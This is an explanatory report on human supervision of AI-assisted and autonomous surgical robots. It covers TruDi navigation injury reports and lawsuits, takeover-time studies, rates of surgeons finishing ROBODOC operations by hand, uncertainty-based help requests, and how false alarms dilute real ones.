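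In the system's first three years or so on the market, before the change, the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. Since the change, it has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. According to these reports, at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, mostly after the system allegedly gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. Fluid from around the brain leaked through one patient's nose, a surgeon punctured the base of another patient's skull, and two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

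Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that surgeons were using a TruDi system when something went wrong. The company said there was "no credible evidence" connecting the system or its AI with any injury.

Reports per year rose roughly ninefold, but we can't tell whether the risk per operation rose without knowing how many operations took place in each period. The risk could have stayed the same if surgeons used the system nine times as often. The FDA warns that reports often lack detail, that several sometimes describe the same incident, and that they cannot by themselves show who or what was to blame. The count could also be too low, because surgeons can't report display errors they never discover.

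The reports also contain little information about the role of AI. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports, filed between 2021 and October 2025, about devices on the FDA's list of products that use AI. At least 115 of them mention problems with software, algorithms or programming. Acclarent says the machine learning in TruDi identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon chooses. The instrument's position comes from electromagnetic tracking, according to a summary that Innolitics, a medical-software company, wrote of an FDA clearance. The position on the screen could therefore be wrong even if the AI worked perfectly.

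Such errors are older than the AI in TruDi. In FDA's *Navigational Accuracy Errors Associated with Frameless Stereotaxic Navigation Systems* (2017), the agency warned surgeons about inaccurate navigation during operations. TruDi itself has had several recalls for faults of this kind:

- In September 2023, Acclarent told hospitals to stop using certain curettes (scraping instruments) with one version of the software, because the screen showed the tip in the wrong place. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) gives the cause as a change in software design and does not mention AI.
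- In July 2024, Integra recalled 265 suction instruments with faulty calibration, which could also make the tip appear in the wrong place, as listed in RegDataLab's *Z-2507-2024 Class II Ongoing* (2024).
- In October 2025, Integra recalled 1,198 adapters because some combinations of parts might not meet the specified accuracy, according to RegDataLab's *Z-0420-2026 Class II Ongoing* (2025).

Calibration faults in individual instruments would be hard for a surgeon to catch, because checking one instrument doesn't test the others. A surgeon might touch a landmark with the registration pointer, see a perfect match, and then pick up a suction instrument whose tip the system shows in the wrong place. To find this kind of fault, the surgeon has to repeat the check with each instrument.

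Even a system that works properly has some error. Innolitics lists TruDi's specified accuracy as 2 millimeters root mean square, an average that gives large errors extra weight. In bench tests the error was about 0.55 millimeters, and the clearance required no clinical data. If the errors in each direction followed a bell curve, a system that only just met the specification would be off by more than 3 millimeters about 8% of the time, which could matter a great deal beside an artery.

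### The two lawsuits

Two of the patients sued in Texas after a balloon sinuplasty, in which the surgeon inflates a small balloon to widen the opening of a sinus. Erin Ralph had a stroke after her operation in June 2022, and Donna Fernihough had a stroke on the day of her operation in May 2023. Each suit alleges that the AI contributed to damage to a carotid artery, which supplies the brain. Fernihough's suit also alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology before adding it. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it only distributed the system. Reuters could not verify the allegations. The same surgeon performed both operations, so the cases are not independent evidence about the device.

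Before suing Acclarent, Ralph asked a court to make the company testify. She wanted to investigate three possible explanations for her injury, according to the appeals court opinion, *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas* (Walker, 2024). The surgeon might have been negligent, the doctor monitoring her nerves during the operation might have misread or failed to pass on a warning, or the navigation system might have been defective. Her lawyer told the court that, according to the surgeon's records, the surgeon "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery", and that a representative of the monitoring company had indicated that everything seemed to be working. The appeals court ruled that Ralph had not justified questioning Acclarent before filing a suit, and did not decide what had caused her injury.

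The lawyer's account of the surgeon's records, if accurate, fits several explanations. The display might have been wrong in a way the camera view could not reveal, or the surgeon might have trusted it despite visible signs of danger. The display might also have been right while the surgeon was paying attention to something else. Reuters could not read the records because a judge had restricted access to them.

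Both suits were still in progress when Reuters reported on them in February 2026. In March the AI Incident Database, a public register, added Ralph's operation as *Incident 1436* (2026), and in June it added Fernihough's as *Incident 1528* (2026). Neither entry records a verdict or settlement.

TruDi can archive data. If a hospital kept the instrument positions shown on the screen, investigators could narrow down the explanations by comparing them with the site of the injury on a later scan. If the screen had shown the instrument at the artery, the display was right, and investigators would need to find out why the surgeon did not act on it. If it had shown the instrument somewhere safe, the display was wrong, and they would need the endoscope video to judge whether the surgeon could have noticed the error.

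## Taking over from a robot: how fast and how often

A surgeon who notices that a robot is cutting in the wrong place still has to take control of the instrument. No study appears to have timed surgeons doing this with a robot operating autonomously, but researchers have timed similar reactions in simulators, and hospitals have recorded how often surgeons had to finish a robot's work by hand.

### The steps of a takeover

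To take effective control from the robot, the surgeon must notice that something is wrong, look at the right place, understand the problem, grasp the controls, line them up with the instruments, and act. A surgeon who is already watching the instrument doesn't need time to look, and an alarm can alert the surgeon that something is wrong.

A surgical console makes looking and grasping harder. On a da Vinci, the surgeon leans into a viewer that shows only the camera image and blocks their view of the room. A surgeon who has sat back while the robot works must lean in again to see what it has done.

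A robot working by itself moves the instruments, while the hand controls may stay where the surgeon left them. The surgeon then has to turn the controls to match the instruments' angle before taking over, or the instruments could jump.

A surgeon supervising a bone-milling robot stands beside the patient and can stop the cutter with a button. Finishing the cut by hand takes much longer, because the team must first free the leg from the robot and set up hand tools. *THINK surgical TSolution-One® (Robodoc) total knee arthroplasty* (Liow, Chin and colleagues, 2017) describes knee replacements in which pins in the thigh bone and shin bone attach the leg rigidly to a frame on the robot.

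### Taking over a simulated car from a surgical console

The closest thing to a timed takeover at a surgical console is a driving experiment. In *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover* (2025), Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues connected a da Vinci console to a driving simulator. They attached pieces of a 3D-printed steering wheel to the hand controls and turned two of the pedals into an accelerator and a brake. The 15 participants, mostly young adults, all had driving licenses and got a minute each to practice.

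Each participant then went on four simulated rides. The car drove itself for 40 to 60 seconds while the participant kept their head out of the viewer and typed a text message. Then an alarm sounded and the car handed over control. On two rides, a pedestrian stepped into the road from behind a vending machine, and the alarm sounded three seconds before the car would reach them. On the other two, the alarm was false and the pedestrian stayed on the sidewalk. One ride of each kind had an oncoming car. Participants knew they would lose points for braking unnecessarily.

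On average, participants first moved the wheel or a pedal 2.8 seconds after the alarm on rides that ended in a collision, and 2.7 seconds on the others. That left them 0.2 or 0.3 seconds before they reached the pedestrian. These times measure only the first movement, so effective control must have come later. In *Situation Awareness at Autonomous Vehicle Handover*, a pilot study by Nagy, Drexler and colleagues, seven participants got the same three-second warning, and the car was already drifting out of its lane by the time they looked into the viewer.

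Collisions were common, mostly with the curb, and were more frequent on the second ride than on the first, even though the second alarm was false. When the alarm was false, handing over control created a danger that had not existed before. Not all participants realized this. After one false alarm, 73% correctly blamed the automation, and after the other, 60% did. A surgical robot could also injure a patient if a false alarm made it suddenly hand over control of an instrument deep inside the body.

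After each ride, participants answered questions about their surroundings, such as what had caused the emergency and which way the road turned. They gained a point for each right answer and lost one for each wrong answer. They averaged 3.9 points on rides without a collision and 2.8 on rides with one, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. On the third ride, and again on the fourth, people with higher scores had significantly fewer collisions. Faster reactions were not associated with fewer collisions. Levendovics and colleagues conclude that understanding the situation matters more than merely perceiving it.

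That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The team tested the four rides separately, and neither significant result would remain significant after a standard correction for four comparisons. Participants answered the questions after the ride, so a crash could have made them forget details. Some questions, such as one about the color of the pedestrian's pants, had little to do with avoiding a collision. The study found no link between reaction time and collisions, but with only 15 people it could rule out only a strong one.

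Awareness scores rose over the four rides and there were fewer collisions on the last two, while takeover time stayed about the same. Practice may have helped people respond better but not sooner. However, everyone did the rides in the same order, so the later rides may simply have been easier.

These times come from a driving task, so they can't serve as takeover times for surgery. Participants were texting and could not see the road, which made one part of the takeover harder than it should be for a supervising surgeon. Other parts were easier. An alarm alerted participants that something was wrong, and the steering wheel could only rotate, so they never had to line up the controls with instruments that had moved. The team plans to add a comparison group that watches the road throughout, which would be closer to supervision.

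Takeover times vary much more when there is no emergency. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* describes a study of 26 people in a simulated car traveling at 70 mph. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, and took longer if they had been doing something else. Nothing on the road required a quick response, so the longest times partly reflect people who saw no need to hurry. Neville Stanton, one of the researchers, argued that designers should allow for the full range of times instead of the average. If a surgical robot's warning lasted only as long as the average takeover, it would be too short for many surgeons.

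### Finding a bleeding vessel on video

In *AI Enhanced Surgeons’ Faster Responses To Intraoperative Bleeding In Laparoscopic Surgery* (2026), Zhang, Cai and colleagues measured how quickly surgeons can find bleeding in videos of keyhole surgery. They randomly assigned 77 surgeons to watch 20 clips with or without an AI that drew a box around bleeding. The surgeons had to click on each bleeding site as soon as they could.

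| | With AI marking | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to a correct click | 2.31 seconds | 3.13 seconds |
| Bleeding sites found | 18 | 15 |
| Share found within 2 seconds | 52% | 35% |
| Average clicks needed | 2.36 | 3.36 |

All these differences were statistically significant, and surgeons with the AI also reported less negative emotion. The surgeons only had to click, but in an operation they would have to bring an instrument to the vessel and press on it or clamp it to control the bleeding. They also knew that they were looking for bleeding, had nothing else to do and were using a mouse, which probably made their times shorter than they would be for someone supervising a robot that rarely causes bleeding.

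In a separate test, the AI model detected bleeding in 88% of the clips that contained it. A surgeon who had come to rely on the box might be slower to notice bleeding the model missed, which would be a form of automation bias.

Even short delays matter if the robot keeps moving:

distance traveled = speed × time

Suppose a tool moves at 5 millimeters per second. In 2.3 seconds it travels 11.5 millimeters, and in 3.13 seconds almost 16. If the nearest structure that must not be cut is 2 millimeters away, a supervisor who needs 2.3 seconds can protect it only if the tool moves slower than about 0.9 millimeters per second. These are not measured values for any robot, and a surgeon with a hand on the stop button might react faster than one who has to find a spot and click on it. But slowing the robot near delicate structures still gives the surgeon more time to react.

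### What a surgeon at the console can miss

A surgeon can watch the camera image closely and still miss what is happening around the patient. The review *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery* notes that surgeons at a console cannot clearly see the operating table, the team or the robot's arms. The robot's arms often collide with each other, with the assistant's arm or with the patient, and the review attributes the collisions between robot arms to the surgeon's reduced awareness. Surgeons who are still learning may block out the room more because operating takes them more concentration.

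*Team members' reflections in debriefings after simulated robot-assisted surgery* (Krog, Spanager and colleagues, 2025) reports how six Danish teams discussed a simulated kidney operation with massive bleeding. An assistant surgeon who also had experience at the console described the console surgeon as "somewhat detached from what is happening in the room". Assistants at the bedside could see how worried the anesthesia staff were, while the console surgeon depended on someone speaking up. In one simulation, the console surgeon asked whether everyone agreed that they would soon have to switch to open surgery, and nobody answered.

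Communication from the surgeon to the anesthesiologist can also fail. The two anesthesiologists in the study were reasonably concerned that blood could be collecting outside the camera's view, so they did not fully trust the surgeon's assurance that the bleeding had stopped.

This evidence comes from teleoperation and consists largely of observations and people's own accounts. It doesn't show how often a surgeon misses something important. Immersion also shields the surgeon from distractions, and colleagues can warn the surgeon about things the camera doesn't show. But the review reports that assistants and nurses may also become disengaged when the surgeon controls more of the instruments and they have less to do. An autonomous robot might leave them even less to do.

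A supervisor who sat outside the viewer, watching both the room and a screen, could see the robot's arms more easily but would have to lean into the viewer before taking over, as the drivers did. A surgeon who stays in the viewer can respond sooner to a problem at the instrument's tip, but would respond later to one at the other end of the arm.

### Why stopping the robot may not be enough

If a robot has cut a vessel, the surgeon may be able to switch to teleoperation and control the bleeding from the console. If not, the team has to remove the instruments, detach the robot and open the patient, which surgeons call emergency undocking. The console surgeon also has to scrub before operating at the table. One console surgeon in the Danish simulations found this stage frustrating, because the robot was still in the way and there was nothing useful to do.

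A robot's arm sometimes keeps a patient alive by controlling bleeding. In *Emergency undocking in robotic surgery* (Ryan, Shakir and Francis, 2026), 52 experts from ten countries took part in four rounds of questions about how a team should detach the robot in an emergency. All 40 respondents in the last round agreed that an arm controlling bleeding should stay in place until the team has another way to control it. The experts also agreed that the team should remove the instruments immediately if nobody can control the bleeding or if the patient's heart or breathing is failing.

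An automatic stop therefore needs to do different things in different situations. If the robot opens its gripper and withdraws, it may release a vessel it was holding closed. If it freezes, it may keep that vessel closed but block access to another one. The panel considered teleoperated robots and based its advice on expert opinion, not a comparison of patients' outcomes. Still, 35 of the 52 experts had been through at least one emergency undocking. Only 28 worked in a unit with a formal protocol for it.

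Hübler, Hensel and colleagues (2026), in *Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery*, timed how quickly teams could undock a robot and begin resuscitation when a dummy patient's heart stopped. Six teams at a German hospital each went through the emergency three times, half with a da Vinci and half with a Hugo, a robot made by Medtronic. Undocking itself took an average of 20.8 seconds with the da Vinci and 41.0 seconds with the Hugo. Teams began chest compressions an average of 58 seconds after the start of the emergency in the first round and 32 seconds after it in the third, which came without warning several months later. Training and repetition may both have contributed to the improvement.

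In an earlier study by the same group, undocking from real patients took 4.0 minutes with the da Vinci and 5.6 minutes with the Hugo. Those teams had no emergency and so no need to hurry, but their times suggest that an emergency undocking could take longer with a real patient than in a simulation. The dummy was also not bleeding, so the teams could remove every arm without first finding another way to hold a vessel closed.

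Suppose a patient is losing 200 milliliters of blood a minute (an invented figure). At the speeds in the bleeding experiment, the AI's marking would save about 3 milliliters by helping the surgeon find the vessel sooner. The patient would lose about 70 milliliters during the 20.8 seconds it takes to undock a da Vinci. The first few seconds can matter more than this comparison suggests, because blood may obscure the vessel. But if the team has to undock, most of the delay comes after the surgeon has noticed the problem.

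### How often surgeons have had to finish by hand

Surgeons have had to take over from autonomous robots during real joint replacements. ROBODOC, a robot that mills bone, was in use by 1992, and several hospitals have published how often their surgeons had to abandon it and continue by hand.

The highest-quality hip study is *Comparison of robotic-assisted and manual implantation of a primary total hip replacement*, a randomized trial by Honl, Dierk and colleagues (2003). For knees, *Complications and downsides of the robotic total knee arthroplasty*, by Nogalo, Meena and colleagues (2022), collects figures from several hospitals, including results by Chun, Liow, Siebert and their colleagues. *A Perspective on Robotic Assistance for Knee Arthroplasty* covers the first 100 ROBODOC knee replacements at a hospital in Frankfurt.

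| Operations | Robot | Attempted | Switched to manual | Recorded reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hips, Honl | ROBODOC | 74 | 13 (18%) | System failure |
| Joint replacements, Chun | ROBODOC | 100 | 22 (22%) | Various |
| Knees, Liow | ROBODOC | 31 | 3 (10%) | One motor error, two errors in the robot's working area |
| Knees, Frankfurt | ROBODOC | 100 | 5 (5%) | Technical problems |
| Knees, Siebert | CASPAR | 70 | 1 (1%) | Defective registration marker |

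Nogalo and colleagues say in one place that Chun's study included 62 operations, but their percentages and overall total are consistent only with 100 operations. The range in the table matches the 1% to 22% that another review, *Robotic systems in total knee arthroplasty*, gives for knee replacements.

Only ten of Chun's 22 abandoned operations were takeovers from a robot that had started to cut. The rate of takeovers during milling was therefore 10%, less than half the figure that reviews usually quote. In the other twelve, the surgeons gave up on the robot during planning in two, after anesthesia but before the first incision in five, and after opening the joint but before milling in five. These earlier cases still wasted time, and some patients were already under anesthesia or had an open joint.

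For comparison, *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* summarizes individual hospitals' reports on robotic surgery in general. On average, the robot malfunctioned in 3% of procedures, and in 0.9% a failure led surgeons to switch to another method. The bone mills did worse in most of the studies above, but they were different machines doing different work, so this doesn't show that autonomy caused the difference.

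### Who or what stopped the robot

The published figures rarely show who decided to stop. The recorded reasons suggest that in many cases the machine could not continue, so the surgeon had little to notice. According to Liow and colleagues, errors in the working area are common with this type of robot and occur when the system calculates that the knee is outside the cutter's reach. The manufacturer sends an employee to each operation to control the robot and help fix such problems.

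Registration can also fail before any cutting starts. *Mid-to Long-Term Survival of Total Knee Arthroplasty in Hemophilic Arthropathy* covers patients with knees badly damaged by repeated bleeding. Surgeons abandoned the robot in ten operations, six because the bone was so deformed that the points needed for registration no longer existed, and four because the tendon below the kneecap got in the way of the cutter.

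The surgeons probably made the decision in those four cases. Liow and colleagues explain that the robot cannot distinguish types of tissue, so the surgeon has to hold soft tissue out of the cutter's path or stop the cutter. This tests the surgeon's supervision, because the robot can damage a tendon while following its plan perfectly.

A count of abandoned operations includes only those where the surgeon noticed the danger to a tendon in time. Nogalo and colleagues list a torn patellar tendon among 32 robotic knee replacements in one trial and two scraped tendons among 50 in another. Liow and colleagues saw no scraped tendons. We can't calculate what share of these dangers surgeons caught without knowing how often a tendon came close to the cutter. A high rate of switching to manual surgery could mean that the robot often fails, that the surgeon is alert, or both.

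The hip trial shows how much harm can occur even when no one abandons the robot. Of the 61 patients whose robotic operations went ahead as planned, 11 later dislocated the new hip, compared with 3 of the 80 who had manual surgery. Eight of the 61 needed another operation because of repeated dislocations and a pronounced limp, while no patient in the manual group did. In every repeat operation, the surgeons found a torn tendon in a muscle that stabilizes the hip.

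Honl and colleagues blamed muscle damage for the dislocations, although the robot had positioned the implants more accurately than surgeons did by hand. The cutter could have caused the damage, or the way the surgeons exposed the bone for it. Either way, nothing had led the surgeons to abandon the robot. The comparison leaves out the 13 patients whose operations switched to manual, so the groups were no longer fully randomized. But even if none of those 13 had dislocated a hip, the rate would have been 15% with the robot and 4% without it.

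### What happened after the switch

Reports contain less information about how patients fared after surgeons took over. The account of the Frankfurt operations describes all five switches as successful, but Liow and colleagues reported that 3.2% of their patients needed an early repeat operation because of technical errors after the surgeons abandoned the robot. Their percentages fit the trial with 31 robotic patients, so this was probably one of the three patients whose operations they switched. The part of the implant attached to the shin bone was too far toward the outside of the knee, and surgeons replaced it 20 months later.

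Three cases are far too few to estimate how often a takeover goes wrong. But this patient's experience shows that the time until a surgeon has control is not enough to judge a takeover, because the surgeon finished the operation and the result was still not good enough. A surgeon who takes over partway through may also have to work with bone that the robot has already partly cut, which could make it harder to position ordinary cutting guides.

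*Robotic systems in total knee arthroplasty* recommends that surgeons who use a robot also be fully qualified to do the operation conventionally. Most surgeons in the early studies had presumably learned to replace joints by hand, so their results after taking over from the robot may not apply to later surgeons with less manual practice.

### Newer robots

Surgeons seem to abandon the robot less often as they gain experience. *Comparative Efficacy and Precision of Robot-Assisted vs. Conventional Total Knee Arthroplasty*, a meta-analysis of randomized trials, reports that most switches occurred among teams new to the robot. It suggests that the causes were registration failures, faults in the robot's arm and unfamiliarity with the system. Inexperience can't explain all the variation between hospitals, though, since the Frankfurt surgeons switched in only five of their first 100 knee operations.

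The evidence on newer supervised robots is sparse. Nogalo and colleagues include a study of 115 patients who had a knee replacement with the TSolution One, a later version of ROBODOC. They list one complication definitely related to the device, a metal tack left in the thigh bone. They give no figure for abandoned operations, so it is unclear whether there were any.

US safety reports cover more recent operations but, as with TruDi, they don't provide a rate. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* analyzes 521 reports to the FDA from 2017 to 2021, of which 71 (about 14%) mention a switch to manual surgery. It covers robotic hip replacement in general, so it also can't show how often surgeons had to take over from a robot that was cutting by itself. The most common hardware failure was a broken handle or platform used to hammer the implant into place,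 which has little to do with autonomy.

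## Robots that ask for help or step in

In many of the abandoned joint replacements, the robot could not continue, so the surgeon had little to decide. A robot that handles soft tissue may continue while making a mistake, so something else has to trigger the change of control. Either a person watches and decides when to step in, or the robot triggers the change based on measurements of its own uncertainty or the surgeon's workload.

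Thompson, Koe and colleagues (2025) point out in *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* that a supervisor who must decide when to intervene has to watch the robot all the time and predict accurately what it will do next. They built a robot that requests help instead.

### How often people corrected research robots

*Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2022) describes how an operator supervises the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) as it sews together two ends of bowel. The software proposes plans for where the stitches should go, and the operator chooses one and watches. If a stitch misses, the operator uses a screen to shift the tool a few millimeters and has the robot try again. SRT-H, the gallbladder robot from the same university, needed no such help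 in its test.

| Robot and tissue | Work done | Corrections by a person |
|---|---|---|
| STAR, artificial bowel | 118 stitches | 20 |
| STAR, live pigs | 86 stitches | 29 |
| SRT-H, pig gallbladders outside the body | 8 procedures of 17 steps | 0 |

In the four live pigs, the operator corrected about one stitch in three, for a total of 29 corrections and between 4 and 11 per animal. These counts exclude adjusting the robot's position before the first stitch and approving each firing of the needle. Supervision took about 10 minutes of an average 62-minute procedure. An earlier STAR for open surgery had placed 57.8% of its stitches without any adjustment. By comparison, a surgeon who sewed a fifth pig's bowel by hand repositioned the needle nine times in 21 stitches.

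These figures include only the errors that the operator noticed, so they don't show how many went unnoticed. STAR's errors were also fairly easy for the operator to deal with, because a misplaced stitch stays where it is and the operator could redo it without hurrying.

SRT-H completed its eight procedures without human intervention, but it corrected itself about six times per procedure, according to ZME Science. Someone watching would have seen the robot begin to go wrong nearly 50 times and would have been right to do nothing each time. In one case shown by Kim and colleagues, the clip applier moved toward both tubes at once before the software redirected it to one. Axel Krieger said in Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) that the team ran the robot quite slowly so that people could intervene. With a live patient, the surgeon would have to decide within seconds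 whether the robot was about to recover.

### Knowing when to step in

Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, studied the decision to step in using a task very unlike surgery, in which 27 people supervised a simulated robot exploring tunnels. On each of four maps, the robot eventually ran into trouble, for example by getting stuck in a narrow passage. Participants could step in once per map by marking a point for the robot to drive to. Everyone saw the same recording until they stepped in, and the team then continued the simulation to measure how much ground the robot covered.

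The 11 novices stepped in earlier than the others, and their help made no significant difference to the ground covered. The 11 people with intermediate experience and the five experts waited longer, and the robot did better with their help than alone. One expert thought afterward that the robot might have sorted itself out if given more time. On one map, the robot did better without human help. Yet the novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as the experts' 6.8, while the intermediate group averaged only 4.2. (Eight of the 27 gave no rating.)

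The study had only five experts, and the analysis seems to treat each person's four decisions as if they came from four different people, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The experts' experience was with robots and this simulator. A senior surgeon with a new robot knows the operation well but may be a novice at predicting what it will do, and the study cannot show which kind of knowledge matters more.

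Waiting also does little harm in a tunnel, where a stuck robot mostly loses time. If a surgical robot is about to clip the wrong duct, stepping in early may be better, even if the robot would usually have recovered.

Most participants, especially the novices, preferred that the robot ask for help rather than leave them to decide when to give it.

### How a robot can detect that it needs help

Thompson and colleagues' robot is a research version of the da Vinci that pulls a piece of tissue into a target shape, much as a surgeon pulls tissue aside to reach what lies beneath. A depth camera records the tissue's current shape, and a neural network compares it with the target and proposes a movement for the gripper. The robot makes the movement and repeats the process until the proposed movements are close to zero. The network learned to do this entirely in simulation, on a soft box, so real tissue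 can easily differ from anything in its training.

To estimate uncertainty, the team trained five copies of the network on the same 11,566 examples, starting each copy from different random values. In familiar situations, the copies should propose similar movements. In unfamiliar ones, they may disagree. The robot follows the average proposal, and the software calculates how far the five are spread around it:

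spread = (|p₁ − p̄|² + |p₂ − p̄|² + … + |p₅ − p̄|²) / 5

Here p₁ to p₅ are the movements that the five copies propose, and p̄ is their average. The software makes a similar calculation for how the gripper should turn.

The spread itself turned out to be a poor guide, because it was much the same in trials that succeeded and trials that failed. What separated them was how the spread changed when the robot made its first movement:

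change = spread after the first movement − spread before it

After the first movement, the spread among the copies fell more in successful trials than in failed ones. The team used 30 trials on chicken to set the thresholds. The robot would ask for help unless the spread fell by at least 0.310 for position, or 0.487 for rotation.

Requiring a larger fall catches more failures but also produces more needless requests. Thompson and colleagues count the harm from both:

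harm = missed failures + q × needless requests

where q is the chance that a needless request leads to a failure somewhere else, for instance because it distracts the supervisor from another robot or patient. The right threshold therefore depends on what else the supervisor is doing.

The team then ran 20 new trials on chicken and 20 on beef, without resetting the thresholds for beef. When the robot asked for help, a person finished the task by teleoperation. Without help, the robot would have failed in 21 of the 40 trials.

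| Signal used | Failures caught, out of 21 | Needless requests, out of 19 | Share of requests that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 19 | 4 | 83% |
| Rotation | 19 | 8 | 70% |
| Either one | 20 | 9 | 69% |

With the position signal, the failure rate fell from 52.5% to 5%. It fell because the robot mostly handed over when it should have, not because it handled tissue better; people finished 23 of the 38 successful trials. Responding to either signal caught one more failure than responding to position alone, but led to five more needless requests. By the team's formula, that is worthwhile only if q is below one in five.

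The request comes after a single movement, so the person may take over before much has gone wrong. This could matter a great deal because takeovers can be slow, although the paper gives no takeover times. The thresholds apply only to that first movement, so they would not catch a problem that arises later. The sample is also small, and missing 2 of 21 failures is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 30%.

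Ten more trials used two arms, with a person controlling the left one and the robot the right. The position signal produced seven requests for help, only one of them necessary, while the rotation signal produced only the necessary one. Rotation had been the less accurate signal in the 40 one-arm trials, so those results would have been a bad guide to which signal to use for the two-arm task.

### Why most alarms could be false

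The position signal did badly with two arms partly because there was only one failure to find. In the one-arm trials, more than half the attempts would have failed, so even a mediocre alarm would often have been right. A robot fit for patients would fail far less often, and this changes what an alarm means:

share of alarms that are real = (h × r) / (h × r + f × (1 − r))

Here r is the share of steps that fail, h is the share of failures that set off the alarm, and f is the share of successful steps that set it off.

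Suppose 1 step in 100 fails, and the alarm catches 95% of failures but also goes off on 5% of good steps. In 10,000 steps, the alarm would go off for 95 of the 100 failures and 495 of the 9,900 good steps, so only 95 of the 590 alarms, about 16%, would be real. With the hit and false-alarm rates of the position signal from the one-arm trials, about 4% would be real.

The more reliable the robot is, the smaller the share of alarms that are real. If only 1 step in 1,000 failed and the false-alarm rate stayed at 5%, fewer than 2% of alarms would be real. If 1 step in 100 failed, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to just under 1% for half of the alarms to be real.

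Whether such an alarm relieves the surgeon depends on what the surgeon does between alarms. In the example, only five of the 9,410 steps that produce no alarm fail. Without the alarm system, a surgeon watching every step would have to catch more than 95% of failures to do better, and little of the evidence on attention and judgment suggests that surgeons could. So an alarm that is wrong five times out of six could still make the operation safer.

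The surgeon also has to respond properly to real alarms, though, and will have learned to expect nothing wrong because most alarms are false. If they dismiss 40% of the real ones, the share of failures caught drops from 95% to 57%. Participants in the Leipzig experiments had a similar problem with the self-stopping drill, which also stopped whenever something blocked its camera.

Thompson and colleagues avoid this problem by having a person take over after every request. A false alarm then wastes time but cannot lead anyone to dismiss a real one. With 17 steps, as in SRT-H's test, the example gives an average of one alarm per operation, which seems tolerable. More frequent checks would be less tolerable. If the robot checked itself every few seconds, the same 5% would produce many false alarms in each step.

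SRT-H checks itself every three seconds. When a correction seems necessary, its planner raises a flag, and the robot adjusts its movement rather than calling a surgeon. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that the flag was 95% accurate and that the planner chose the right type of correction 70% of the time. The 95% is hard to interpret without knowing how often corrections were necessary. If they were necessary at 5% of the checks, a planner that never raised the flag would also be 95% accurate.

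### Failures without a warning

An alarm triggered by disagreement among the five copies of the network won't go off if they all produce the same wrong movement. This can easily happen because the copies were trained on the same examples and receive the same camera data. If those examples never included a certain kind of tissue, all five copies may respond as if it were a kind they were trained on. They also can't allow for a vessel hidden from the camera behind the tissue.

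The five copies also compute only how to move the gripper to reach the target shape. Their outputs can agree perfectly even when the target shape is a bad one or the pull will tear the tissue. The team counted a trial as a success if the tissue reached the target, so tearing was not among the failures they tried to predict. A bone mill with a faulty registration would have the same weakness.

The surgeon has to notice the failures for which the robot doesn't ask for help. The robot's movements may look smooth and purposeful until it has caused damage, and a surgeon who trusts it to ask for help may have stopped watching by then. Bainbridge's question of who notices when the alarm fails therefore applies even to a robot that is good at estimating its uncertainty.

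A second check helps most if it uses different information, such as the force on the gripper or a view from another camera. Training more copies of the same network would help less, since they would probably miss the same errors. The alarm is useful either way, but a hospital that lets the surgeon stop watching needs to know how often the robot fails without asking for help. Forty trials on chicken and beef are far too few to measure that.

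### A suction robot triggered by the surgeon's workload

A robot can also monitor the person using it. *A neurotechnological aid for semi-autonomous suction in robotic-assisted surgery* (Barragan, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that starts sucking up blood when the user's brain signals and eye movements suggest a heavy mental load. A surgeon at a da Vinci console can control only two instrument arms at a time, so surgeons who do their own suction have to let go of another instrument, clear the blood and switch back.

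The team first tested whether software could recognize high workload. Eight people moved small objects between pegs, sometimes with the controls reversed so that the instrument went left when the hand went right. Using brain signals alone, the software distinguished normal from reversed trials with 78% accuracy, but it needed almost three minutes of data for its best result. Ten students then passed a needle through a simulator that sometimes filled with artificial blood. The team added eye tracking, which measured pupil size, where the students looked and for how long. The best accuracy was 80%, and 25 seconds of data gave an accuracy within about three percentage points of that.

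Half the trials were hard and half were easy, so guessing would have been right about 50% of the time. But the software learned to recognize the harder version of a task, which is not quite the same as recognizing workload. Blood spreading across the picture changes where people look, whether or not they are struggling, and the eye tracker may have detected that change. The team also trained and tested the combined system on data from the same people in the same session, so the 80% may not hold for a new surgeon or for the same surgeon on another day.

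In the second experiment, students did the needle task with the suction robot and with suction they controlled themselves. The paper reports eight participants in one place and ten in another.

| Average | Robot suction | Manual suction |
|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 334 seconds | 486 seconds |
| NASA-TLX workload (sum of six ratings) | 23 | 35 |
| Workload index from brain and eye signals | 0.53 | 0.59 |
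| Switches to the suction tool | 0.8 | 11.2 |
| Share of the picture covered by blood | 14% | 13% |

The differences in time, rated workload and switching were statistically significant, but the difference in the workload index, which triggers the robot, was not. Barragan and colleagues suspect that the suction tool sometimes blocked the view and added a new demand. Alternatively, the index may be a poor measure of workload.

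The experiment shows that students work faster when a robot takes over suction, but not that measuring their workload helped. The robot let them use a third instrument without switching, which could explain the whole benefit. To find out what the brain signals added, the team would have needed to test a robot that started suction whenever the camera showed blood. Such a robot might well do better, since it would not have to collect 25 seconds of data before reacting. For most hospitals, a fair comparison would also include a human assistant at the bedside, who usually handles the suction.

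High workload is an indirect sign that suction is needed. Barragan and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot identify the cause of high workload, so a surgeon struggling with a difficult stitch would get suction too. False triggers could also be common. If a surgeon were overloaded 10% of the time, and the software were right 80% of the time both during overload and outside it, only about 31% of its triggers would come during overload. An unneeded suction tool is less of a nuisance than an unneeded handover, so this error rate may be acceptable for suction but not for cutting.

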